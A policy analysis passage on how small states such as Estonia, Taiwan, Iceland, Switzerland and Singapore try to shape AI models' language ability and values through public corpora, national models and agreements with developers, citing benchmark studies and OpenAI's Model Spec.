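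Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik cite research in which 63% of Estonian users received wrong or distorted answers from popular models. That finding may justify action, but it does not show whether opening the corpus worked. The University of Tartu's public leaderboard, which ranks models on Estonian tasks, can show that newer models do better but not why, because developers also change model size, other data and training methods.

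Taiwan has a useful baseline because its state AI evaluation centre had tested 77 open models from international companies by the end of 2025, just as the corpus opened. MODA reports that the tests included university entrance exam questions and a set on "Taiwan values". The centre could repeat these tests on the companies' next models, though it would face the same problem of separating the corpus's effect from general progress.

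An experiment could solve that problem. MODA could find several hundred facts in agency documents that have never been online, publish a random half of the documents and hold back the rest for two years. If a foreign model released in that time answered questions about the published facts much more accurately than questions about the withheld ones, the corpus would be the obvious explanation. Estonia could make a rougher comparison with its neighbours. Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik write that Lithuania shares its language data selectively, mainly for projects that serve the state, while Latvia concentrates on its own translation platform. If opening the Estonian corpus mattered, foreign models should have improved more in Estonian since 2025 than in Lithuanian or Latvian, though developers might also have given Estonian more attention for other reasons.

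For now, the collections probably have little effect on foreign models' general fluency. Developers turned down the Estonian corpus for years, much of it overlaps with the web, and Taiwan's adds little to the world's Mandarin text. An effect on rare words and obscure local facts is more plausible. The clearest gains so far are domestic. Taiwanese teams are building with the corpus, and agencies have had to find out what text they hold and who owns it.

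### Authors did not agree to this

Eesti Elu reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal and Culture Minister Heidy Purga objected to the Estonian announcement, saying the country's media archives "should not be given away lightly and for free". Pakosta denied that the plan resembled the theft of media content reported in the United States. But most of the corpus comes from the media, and when asked who owns the data, Tavast said he was not a lawyer and could not give a definitive answer. He added that any copyright or privacy restrictions on a text still apply when it is in the corpus.

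A newspaper in a small language such as Estonian could lose sales as well as a fee. It has perhaps a million potential readers and cannot make up lost sales abroad. If a chatbot trained on its archive answers readers' questions, the state has helped a foreign company compete with the people who wrote the text. Newspapers would then employ fewer journalists and publish less Estonian text to train models on, which would defeat the purpose of the policy.

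Estonia plans a law that would allow AI training on all public text unless an opt-out covers it. Authors who object would have to know about the rule and opt out. Taiwan asks its agencies to clear the rights first. Statutes and official documents need no permission, because copyright does not cover them. If a contractor's report quotes someone else's work at length, the agency must get the quoted author's permission and the right to pass it on, or leave the report out.

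Taiwan's approach respects authors but limits the corpus. Most of the Traditional Chinese text that Taiwan would like models to learn from is under copyright, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). This may be one reason the collection has many environmental reports and few novels. Taiwan's AI law of January 2026 did not settle whether developers may train on protected works without permission, and gave the government two years to review the relevant statutes. In *AI模型訓練之授權利用著作討論*, the copyright scholar 章 (2026) argues that companies treat the cost of settling infringement claims as an ordinary business expense. He thinks the law should not accept this, and that authors should get a fair share of the gains.

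### Giving away a bargaining chip

Publishing is also hard to undo. Once a developer has a copy under an irrevocable licence, the government cannot later demand money, a better Estonian voice assistant or a say in how the company tests its models. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of not seeking partnerships solely for public data. A government that published everything in 2025 would have less to offer in 2027, when its archives might be worth more.

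Open terms also prevent a government from choosing who benefits. Pakosta said she would meet the Chinese developer DeepSeek if it asked, but that Estonia takes a different view of countries whose legal systems and values differ from its own. The terms Tavast describes are the same for everyone, so that distinction has no effect.

Tavast replied that Estonia had little to sell. He noted that Meta planned to spend $60 billion on AI that year, almost three times Estonia's state budget, and still had to be persuaded to take the text for free. In his view, Estonia gains if Meta does work it could never afford itself, especially if Meta then releases the model openly.

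That argument is convincing for text that crawlers can already reach. It is weaker for collections that exist nowhere else, because a developer cannot replace them by crawling more of the web. One example is the back catalogue of the public broadcaster ERR, whose use was still under discussion when Pakosta spoke. A government could publish its laws and offer rare archives separately, in exchange for something specific.

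### When the language belongs to a community

Some Indigenous groups want to decide who may use their language data and for what, so payment or credit would not be enough for them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition system from recordings that Māori speakers contributed. It regards itself as the guardian of those recordings rather than their owner, and its licence is meant to ensure that the benefits go to Māori. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies, and it objects to companies selling the language back to Māori after colonial governments tried to suppress it.

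An open licence gives away the control that the community wants to keep, which is a reason not to publish at all. A state agency may also lack the authority to consent on the community's behalf. Taiwan's Council of Indigenous Peoples is part of the government, so a contribution from it does not show that the speakers of each language agreed. The training-only licence would give them some protection, because MODA reviews each applicant and can withdraw access. But it lets developers use the results freely and doesn't direct any benefits back to the community.

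Supporters of publishing answer that a language fares worse if it is missing from AI. According to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, the Estonian authorities consider absence from large models a greater threat to sovereignty than cooperation with global companies. In 台灣大紀元's *AI文化衝擊或超越抖音 台灣擴充主權語料庫拚話語權* (2026), Taiwan's deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu likewise called the corpus the basis for Taiwan's existence in the world of AI. People who can't get good answers in their own language may switch to a larger one, and then they write less in their own. Refusing to publish also doesn't keep a language out of models, since developers can still train on whatever is online, such as the gibberish on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

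But frontier models already include Estonian and Mandarin, so the argument does little to justify overriding Estonian journalists or Taiwanese novelists. It is much stronger for Hakka and Taiwan's Indigenous languages, where a few million words could make a real difference. Speakers of those languages also have the best claim to decide for themselves what to publish. They could, for example, publish a dictionary and school textbooks but keep control of recordings of elders.

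## Do nationally built models reflect local values better?

A government that can't count on foreign companies to use its data can fund its own model. Supporters of national models often expect them to reflect their users' outlook. The most detailed test of that expectation comes from India, where developers have built many models and large surveys record people's beliefs.

### Six Indian models and six global ones

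*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built or adapted for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Gemma, Aya and two versions of Llama. It used two surveys to measure values and two sets of questions to measure knowledge of everyday practices.

The first survey was the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries. The researchers asked each model ten of the survey's questions 100 times each, including how important God is in its life. The answers place each model on a map with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from an emphasis on survival and security to one on self-expression. When asked the questions in their original English form, every Indian model landed farther from India on the map than the United States is.

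The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. They scored the similarity of two sets of answers as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model's lean is then

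lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The bottom line is the largest lean the question allows. A model that answers exactly as Americans do scores −1, one that answers exactly as Indians do scores +1, and one equally close to both scores 0. One of the questions asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
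|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

These rounded figures give Sarvam-M a similarity of about 0.23 to India and 0.59 to the United States. The two countries' similarity to each other is 0.48. Sarvam-M's lean on this question is therefore (0.23 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about −0.7.

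Averaged over all 94 questions, Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards US opinion, more than Mistral 3.1, the French model its developers started from. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards the United States, and the other three Indian models scored close to zero. The global models leaned towards the United States too, though the researchers left out GPT-4o because they could not obtain its answer probabilities.

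Erratic answers can make a weak model look less American, so a score near zero is limited evidence that a model leans less toward American views. On the military question, a model that picked among the five answers at random would score about +0.6, because Indian opinion is spread more evenly than American opinion. Airavata and Gajendra, two of the three models near zero, also did little better than guessing on a test of etiquette.

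Agarwal and colleagues tried telling the models to answer as an average person in India, and tried asking in Hindi. On average, neither moved the Indian models' lean by more than 0.06.

### Local customs and 115 writers

To test knowledge of customs, the researchers asked 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States. All 12 models did better on the American questions, but those may simply have been easier. A fairer test compares an Indian model with the foreign model its developers adapted, which was possible for four of the six:

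| Indian model | Foreign base model | Base model's score on India | Indian model's score on India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 57% | 45% |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 57% | 52% |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 81% | 79% |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 50% | 53% |

Two percentage points is about one question out of 46, so only Gajendra's loss is large. But three of the four models scored lower on knowledge of India after adaptation, and the fourth gained very little.

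On 29 Indian scenarios from NormAd, the test of social norms, Sarvam-M scored 35% and its base model, Mistral 3.1, scored 61%. In one scenario, a guest at a dinner in India passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral 3.1 correctly classified this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

The researchers also recruited 115 Indians to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one writer chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, a custom of the American Independence Day. Essays written with Sarvam-M resembled unaided Indian writing only slightly more than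 essays written with GPT-4o did (0.575 against 0.559 on a scale of textual similarity).

Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, such as food made of "spices that tell a story". So naming the country helped the model choose a dish or a festival, much as it helps models choose the right country's law, but did little to make its style or opinions more Indian.

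These results apply best to national models that were built cheaply. The six Indian models have between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues report that nearly all of them learned to follow instructions from very small datasets or from examples translated from English. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and a model may express different views in conversation. India is also a poor stand-in for Estonia or Iceland, because it has over a billion people, who speak so many languages that questions in Hindi represent only some of them.

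### Should a model repeat what the majority thinks?

In the survey, 53% of Indian respondents called military rule good and 28% called it bad. Sarvam-M and Llama 3.1 8B both assigned a probability of at least 98% to the answer "very bad". By the measure above, Sarvam-M did not reflect Indian opinion on this question. Whether that is a fault depends on how a model should treat majority opinion.

The best argument for reproducing local opinion is that every model favours some answers over others, and if those are not its users' answers, they are usually those of a foreign company that nobody in India elected. Following local opinion is a sensible default for everyday matters. Someone who asks for a polite letter to a landlord wants what counts as polite in their country. A model could also give each view as often as people hold it, so that the 28% would be represented too. This would work badly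 on military rule, because the model would endorse it to one user and condemn it to the next, and neither would learn that Indians disagree. A model that repeats a hostile majority's view of a minority to millions of people could also entrench that view.

A model could instead describe what people think. It could report that about half of the Indians surveyed favoured military rule, set out the arguments on each side and leave the judgement to the user. Anyone can check the figure against the survey. But a description isn't enough for the woman in Tallinn who wants advice about her father, and it requires a model that can report local opinion accurately. The Indian results are discouraging on that point because the models hardly changed their answers when told to speak as an average Indian. Asking them to estimate the percentage of Indians who hold each view would be a fairer test.

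The third possibility is to answer from principles that don't depend on polls. Some rights exist to protect people from majorities, and military rule would abolish the elections through which Indians could later reject it. India's constitution provides for elected government, so a model that opposes military rule is arguably following an Indian commitment that has lasted longer than any survey result. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the principles, and if a company in California chooses them, the complaint about foreign values still applies.

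Each answer suits a different kind of request. Local custom is a good guide to etiquette, description suits political disputes, and a country's constitution is a better source on basic rights than a survey. A lean of −0.22 therefore doesn't mean that 22% of Sarvam-M's answers are wrong. Its mistake about the left hand is a clearer fault because it misstates a custom, which no principle justifies.

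### Islamic inheritance law

A national model can also serve a tradition badly because it is less capable than foreign models. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models in Arabic on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. Islamic law gives close relatives fixed fractions of an estate, which depend on which other relatives survive. If the fractions add up to more than the whole estate, every share shrinks in proportion.

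| Model | All questions | Beginner | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 93.4% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 90.6% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 74.0% | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 48.8% | 57.8% | 39.8% |
| Fanar (Qatar) | 48.1% | 60.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral Saba (France, for Arabic) | 44.5% | 58.6% | 30.4% |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | 42.9% | 58.0% | 27.8% |

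In one case, a man leaves 24,000 to a wife, a daughter, a mother and a sister. Because he has a child, his wife receives an eighth, or 3,000. ALLaM reversed the rule, answering that a wife receives an eighth when there is no child. It then calculated an eighth of 24,000 as 6,000.

Fanar and ALLaM are small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, which the paper gives as a partial explanation for their scores. But Llama 3 is much larger and scored only slightly better. The two leading models are designed to reason through a problem in steps, which seems to matter more here than a focus on Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from published religious rulings, and experts reviewed them. Using Gemini to write the questions may have favoured the Gemini model tested, but it can't explain o3's score.

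The test concerns rules rather than values. Still, it shows that a model doesn't have to share a tradition to apply it correctly. A Muslim family that wanted to divide an estate according to its faith would have got better help from OpenAI's model than from either national model.

### What more Estonian text improved

Local training does improve some things, as Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) show for Estonian in *EstLLM*. They continued pretraining two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Switzerland's Apertus, on 35.7 billion tokens. About a quarter came from the Estonian National Corpus. The rest was English, code, mathematics and instructions, included mostly to keep the models from losing existing abilities.

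On eight Estonian benchmarks, Llama's scores rose by an average of 30.4% and Apertus's by 7.8%. Apertus had been better at Estonian to begin with, but Llama finished ahead. The table compares Meta's own assistant with the final Estonian version:

| Test in Estonian | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | Estonian version |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 38.0% | 61.4% |
| Grammar | 65.7% | 83.1% |
| Inflecting words | 41.7% | 57.8% |
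| School exams | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Trivia | 28.9% | 42.9% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 43.7% | 37.9% |

Estonian speakers noticed the improvement. On a public website where they compared answers without being told which models wrote them, the 8-billion-parameter model tied with DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times larger, for first place among open models. But its average score in English fell from 68.8% to 66.5%.

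Unlike most of the Indian models, this one also gained factual knowledge. The most likely reason is that it was trained on 8.6 billion tokens of text written by Estonians, whereas the Indian developers relied heavily on translated instructions. But Dorkin and colleagues did not test the model's values, and they did not test cultural knowledge separately, because no established Estonian benchmark for it existed. The study shows that a small country can make a foreign model much better at its language, but not whether doing so brings the model's advice closer to Estonian values.

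### What a model inherits from abroad

There is reason to doubt that it does, because much of the Estonian model's behaviour came from elsewhere. Nobody had collected Estonian preference judgements, an example of how little local material exists for the later stages of training, so the team used an English set. Google's Gemma generated some of the Estonian example answers. In a final step, the team copied over part of Meta's post-training directly:

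final model = Estonian model + ½ × (Meta's assistant − Meta's base model)

The expression in brackets is the difference between the parameters before and after Meta's post-training. Adding half of this difference improved the model in both Estonian and English. Dorkin and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have transferred Meta's choices about what to refuse. It may have transferred Meta's handling of contested questions too.

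Foreign influence can enter at every other stage too. Local text is usually a tiny addition to a base model's pretraining data. Singapore adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, by adding 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or about 0.3% of the original amount. Developers may then train the local model to imitate a larger foreign model's answers, or use the foreign model to rate which answers are better.

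Even pretraining a model at home may not make it reflect local values. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained itself, still leaned towards US opinion. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, argues that a developer's location shapes a model's outlook only if its training data largely excludes Western text. The paper's experiment found that Falcon3-7B, from Abu Dhabi, portrayed the Middle East as passive or backward more than GPT-4 did. This is weak support for the argument, because another AI model did the scoring and Falcon is much smaller than GPT-4.

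### Switzerland writes a charter

Switzerland controls more of the process of building its national model than almost any other small state. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team also tried to give the model Swiss values.

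The Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages. They gathered about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects from existing datasets, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to pick out some of them. Apertus and models from Meta and Alibaba generated replies. Qwen3-32B then rated each reply from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, and compared the best replies in pairs. The team trained Apertus to favour the replies that did well. The training therefore depended on how a Chinese company's model interpreted the Swiss principles in each case.

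Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Of the responses that weren't neutral, 97.3% agreed with its articles, and the team concludes that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But the first article calls for clear, accurate and useful answers, and others call for courtesy and the prevention of harm. Most Estonians or Brazilians would probably agree with those too. The survey measured support for the principles, not whether Apertus's answers follow them or sound Swiss.

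Control over training also did not make Apertus the best-informed model about Switzerland. On SwitzerlandQA, a test the team wrote in five languages, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.2%, while Meta's same-sized Llama 3.3 scored 74.3%. At 8 billion parameters, however, Apertus beat Llama by 63.1% to 60.0%. The larger Apertus was also clearly better than Llama 3.3 at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Its translations from standard written Romansh into German scored 44.7, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

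Training from scratch does let a country's developers decide what to leave out of a model's training data. The Latvian company Tilde did this with TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the developers first blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. This probably removed a lot of propaganda, but a topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from what Latvia's Russian speakers or the Kremlin's critics have written on the same subjects. A national model can therefore reflect a view about which of the country's residents it should learn from.

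### Singapore changes its base model

Singapore took the cheaper route of building SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on foreign open-weight models. Its government-backed developer, AI Singapore, switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). A later version, 4.5, also used Qwen. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models built on Nemotron 3, from the US company Nvidia.

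Being able to switch base models keeps Singapore from depending on a single supplier, but its models still inherit traits and limits from each base model. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. As a result, less text in those languages fits into the model's input, and the developers suspect that extra training data helps those languages less. The new models were also trained to match an even larger Nvidia model's predictions at each token.

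The results are better than India's. The 120-billion-parameter version scored higher than Nvidia's own assistant on cultural competence in all seven languages tested, rising from 53 to 72 in Filipino and from 19 to 47 in Tamil. In the 30-billion-parameter version, the cultural scores for Tamil and Thai fell. AI Singapore both builds the models and runs the benchmark, and the cultural questions mostly test whether a model understands local references and don't show whose opinions it favours. Still, the gains suggest that the losses in India were not inevitable.

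### What national models cost and who uses them

Computing time shows how much a state saves by adapting a foreign model. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The SEA-LION figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the reported number of processors by the reported duration.

| Model | Pretraining | Source of guidance in post-training | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | Swiss charter, with Alibaba's model as judge | about 6 million |
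| TildeOpen 30B | Latvia | None (a base model) | about 1.5 million |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nvidia, then Singapore | Singapore's examples, with Nvidia's model as teacher | about 8,700 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nvidia, then Singapore | Singapore's examples, with Nvidia's model as teacher | about 4,500 |

Apertus needed several hundred times as much computing as the larger SEA-LION model, though the processors differ and the figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take 4,096 processors about 90 days and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

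Singapore has budgeted S$70 million for SEA-LION and a second family of models called MERaLiON, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a senior minister of state, told the summit that SEA-LION is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

There is little evidence of how much the models are used. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked which indicators the government used to judge the programme. The digital ministry's written answer, MDDI (2026), named the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Indonesia's GoTo Group as users but gave no figures. If most residents keep using ChatGPT or Gemini, even a model that perfectly reflected Singaporean values would have little effect on the advice they get.

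### Can a national model influence foreign ones?

A national model could have a wider effect if other developers reuse the materials behind it. The clearest case so far is Apertus, whose creators released its training code, data preparation scripts, tests and 46,170 Romansh training examples. Singapore has built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The Estonian team also adapted Apertus, and copied part of its post-training into one version using the same method it had used to copy Meta's. Some of the training on the Swiss charter may therefore have ended up in an Estonian model. However, these are small national projects, and it is unknown whether any frontier developer has used the Swiss material.

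Local tests may have more influence abroad. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* advertises that the joint model ranked first on Singapore's benchmark among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. A large foreign company evidently found the ranking worth publicising, so it has some reason to care about the languages in the test. But the announcement is about the adapted model, and that model's better scores don't mean that Alibaba improved Qwen itself.

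Building a model can also show foreign developers that a country's data is worth using. In preliminary experiments, Dorkin and colleagues got better results from the Estonian National Corpus than from the larger Estonian part of FineWeb2. This result is stronger evidence of the corpus's value than its word count, at least for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on the corpus a second time added almost nothing, so more varied text would probably help more than extra weight on the same documents.

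Training examples and tests also outlast the models they were made for. When Singapore moved from Qwen to Nemotron, it could not transfer what the old model had learned from Southeast Asian text, but it could reuse the same examples and tests with the new one. A foreign developer could use them just as easily. For a small state that wants to influence frontier models, publishing them may therefore matter more than the national model.

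## What can a small government obtain by negotiating with developers?

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers, yet it was the first language other than English in which OpenAI specifically trained GPT-4. Iceland had offered the company texts, experts and volunteers. Other governments have since signed agreements with AI developers, but most of these give people access to a chatbot without changing the model.

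### How Icelandic got into GPT-4

Iceland prepared for years before it approached developers. Between 2018 and 2022 the state spent ISK 1,713 million directly on language technology and about 542 million more through a research fund, according to Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). The total was roughly €16 million. Universities, companies and public institutions, which did most of the work from 2019 onwards, produced a large corpus, voice recordings and tools such as a grammar checker. They released the results under licences that let any company use them for free.

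In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, and its culture minister led a delegation to the United States, where they met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *The land of AI and fire* (Thorsson, 2023) quotes the president as saying that Iceland could not go abroad and "beg big firms", and had come "armed with enthusiasm, knowhow and data". OpenAI made Icelandic one of six special projects in the development of GPT-4. It was the only one about a nation's language, according to *Head start for Icelandic*, a publication by Iceland's Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education.

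Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, recruited 40 volunteers to give GPT-4 prompts, choose the best of four answers to each, and edit it into the answer the model should have given. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on the results. Such preference judgements and example answers influence a model's values more directly than raw text does, although the volunteers' aim was to improve its grammar and cultural knowledge.

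In an earlier attempt, Miðeind had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not write correct Icelandic. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* credits the feedback method with the later progress and claims that the method produces results with just 100 examples. But Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, blamed the earlier failure on the older model, in which the capability "just wasn't there". GPT-4 already wrote much better Icelandic than its predecessors before the volunteers began.

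OpenAI published sample answers from this work, but no scores. When asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 made up one that means "Donaldi the Fool", ChatGPT answered that it was the same as in English, and GPT-4 correctly gave Andrés Önd. These are three generations of model, so the comparison does not show what the volunteers added. After one round of feedback, GPT-4 could explain that Icelandic parents often let babies nap outdoors in prams, but its answer still had several grammar and spelling mistakes, including adjectives in the wrong gender.

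Another of OpenAI's examples concerns which country GPT-4 assumes when a question doesn't name one. Asked in Icelandic how many members sit in parliament, it gave the 63 members of Iceland's Althing. When asked the same question in English, it gave a list that included Britain, Canada, India and Australia.

### Four billion words and a new vocabulary

Iceland later supplied raw text too. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs with Miðeind, reports that OpenAI had received access to more than 4 billion words and had used Iceland's text in GPT-4 Turbo and every model since. This account comes from Iceland's side and covers models only up to September 2024, but it is stronger evidence of use by a frontier developer than Estonia or Taiwan has for its collection.

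Estonia, by contrast, had to persuade Meta to take a corpus of similar size. Icelandic text is scarcer, which may explain part of the difference. The public FineWeb2 dataset contains almost four times as much Estonian as Icelandic, so Iceland's collection probably added more to what a developer could gather alone. Iceland also approached OpenAI early and sent people who could explain what the models were getting wrong.

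Miðeind's tests showed that OpenAI's models had trouble with some rare letters and split Icelandic into too many tokens. The extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use. According to the ministry, computation typically grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens can quadruple it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a larger, more multilingual vocabulary, and the ministry believes the exchange with Miðeind helped. Publishing a corpus would hardly have changed the vocabulary, because a developer decides how to build it before training begins.

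Iceland also gave OpenAI benchmarks, which guided the company's teams and showed gradual improvement with each GPT update, but the ministry does not report the scores. Miðeind's public leaderboard lets anyone compare models' Icelandic, but it does not isolate the effect of Iceland's data. The language's supporters do not consider the problem solved. In November 2026, All Things Nordic's *Icelandic Language Day 2026* (2026) still named AI and the operating systems of everyday devices as the modern challenge to Icelandic.

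Iceland had mixed results with other companies. A Microsoft team leader confirmed that the company had used Iceland's open data to develop a speech recogniser. Google has released Icelandic voices and speech recognition but has not told Iceland whether it used the programme's data.

### What Iceland has asked for since

Iceland's 2024 paper asks developers to explain what kind of data a small language needs, and how much. It also asks them to check that safety rules work in small languages as well as in English, and to report results on a shared set of tests covering many languages.

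The ministry proposes combining those results into a score that rewards a model for doing equally well in every language. Suppose two models each average 80% across ten languages, but one scores 80% in all of them and the other scores 87% in nine and 17% in Icelandic. The ministry does not prescribe a formula, but one option would be to subtract the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary, from the average. The first model would then get 80 and the second 59. Any score of this kind would give developers a reason to improve their models in the languages they handle worst.

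Iceland's requests about culture are less precise. The ministry wants models to know local history and adapt to local norms about acceptable speech. It expects a model asked "Who discovered America?" to name Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and probably Christopher Columbus in English.

The debate in Iceland has since turned to how much the country should depend on foreign companies. In October 2026, a government-appointed group made 69 proposals, including some on language technology, data and copyright (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026). Arnþórsson (2026) calls public data a national resource in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* and wants the state to create its own language model. Einarsson (2026) argues in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* that Iceland need not buy AI sovereignty from abroad.

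Iceland's government continues to make agreements with foreign developers. *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government's IT service centre and cybersecurity team obtained access to a restricted OpenAI model for cyber defence in November 2026. That agreement concerns security, not the Icelandic language or its speakers' values.

### Wales, Greece and Iceland's schools

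Wales followed Iceland's example most closely. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-4's Welsh before the Welsh Government (2024) announced a data partnership to improve how AI works in the language. Greece and the Icelandic education ministry later signed agreements about schools.

| Agreement | What the government contributed | What the company publicly offered | Subject | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
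| Iceland and OpenAI, from 2022 | Text, volunteers' judgements and benchmarks | Work on GPT-4's Icelandic | Language and some cultural knowledge | Icelandic test scores |
| Wales and OpenAI, 2024 | Welsh text in open archives | A partnership to improve Welsh | Language | Welsh test scores, but no agreed target |
| Greece and OpenAI, 2025 | Schools for a pilot, and a joint task force | ChatGPT Edu, teacher training and help for start-ups | Access | Whether schools and start-ups received the services |
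| Iceland and Anthropic, 2025 | Teachers who try Claude and report back | Claude, training materials and support | Access | The number of teachers and their feedback |

None of the announcements sets a score that a model must reach, or a penalty if the company does less than expected. In the Welsh announcement, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, said the company wants its models to understand "as many languages and cultures as possible". This is an aspiration, and nobody could show that OpenAI had failed to honour it. The archives are also open to other developers, so in practice the Welsh agreement is close to ordinary publishing with one interested company.

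The Greek agreement is easier to check because it promises services. OpenAI agreed to help design teacher training and provide technical support, while start-ups would receive credits and mentoring. OpenAI (2025) contains no commitment about how the company's models handle Greek or whose values they reflect. The pilot, led by the Onassis Foundation, a private charity, was to begin in 20 public schools (Carassava, *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools*). Fotopoulou writes in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom* that the plan attracted little attention in the Greek media, which makes public scrutiny less likely.

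In Iceland, a trade union body provided some of that scrutiny. Anthropic (2025) announced what it described as one of the first comprehensive national AI education pilots, for hundreds of teachers. *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, calls that description misleading. The pilot was voluntary, was due to last six months and involved about 7% of the country's primary and secondary teachers. About 260 of them received Claude, and another 300 received Google's Gemini.

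Anthropic said it wanted to help safeguard the Icelandic language but announced no changes to Claude for that purpose. Still, the pilot gave Iceland something to bargain with. Two groups of teachers used products from rival companies and answered a short survey every few weeks. If they recorded mistakes in Icelandic or in accounts of Icelandic life, the ministry could show each company where its product lagged behind the other's. But the groups taught at different levels, so a fair comparison would require testing both models on the same tasks.

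### What developers will change for a country

When OpenAI launched its programme for governments in May 2025, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that it was unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT for them. OpenAI has since set limits in the *Model Spec* (2025), its written rules for how models should behave.

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Guidelines have the lowest level and cover matters such as tone. A model may depart from them when the context suggests it should. A national adaptation of ChatGPT may override guidelines, but it may override stronger rules only where local law requires it. The rule that ChatGPT should be objective is one of these stronger rules, so a national version for consumers has to keep it.

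Under OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives relevant to a question such as assisted dying without taking a stance. Estonia could therefore ask OpenAI to make ChatGPT describe the Estonian debate more accurately, but OpenAI's rules would not let ChatGPT adopt the majority's opinion. ChatGPT should, however, state that clear violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong in every country.

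Another example, about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, may be more useful to communities with customary law. A good answer explains why people value the jirga and mentions criticism of its rulings. An answer that says modern courts should replace it breaks OpenAI's rule. If ChatGPT dismissed Navajo peacemaking in the same way, the Navajo Nation could cite that published rule in its complaint.

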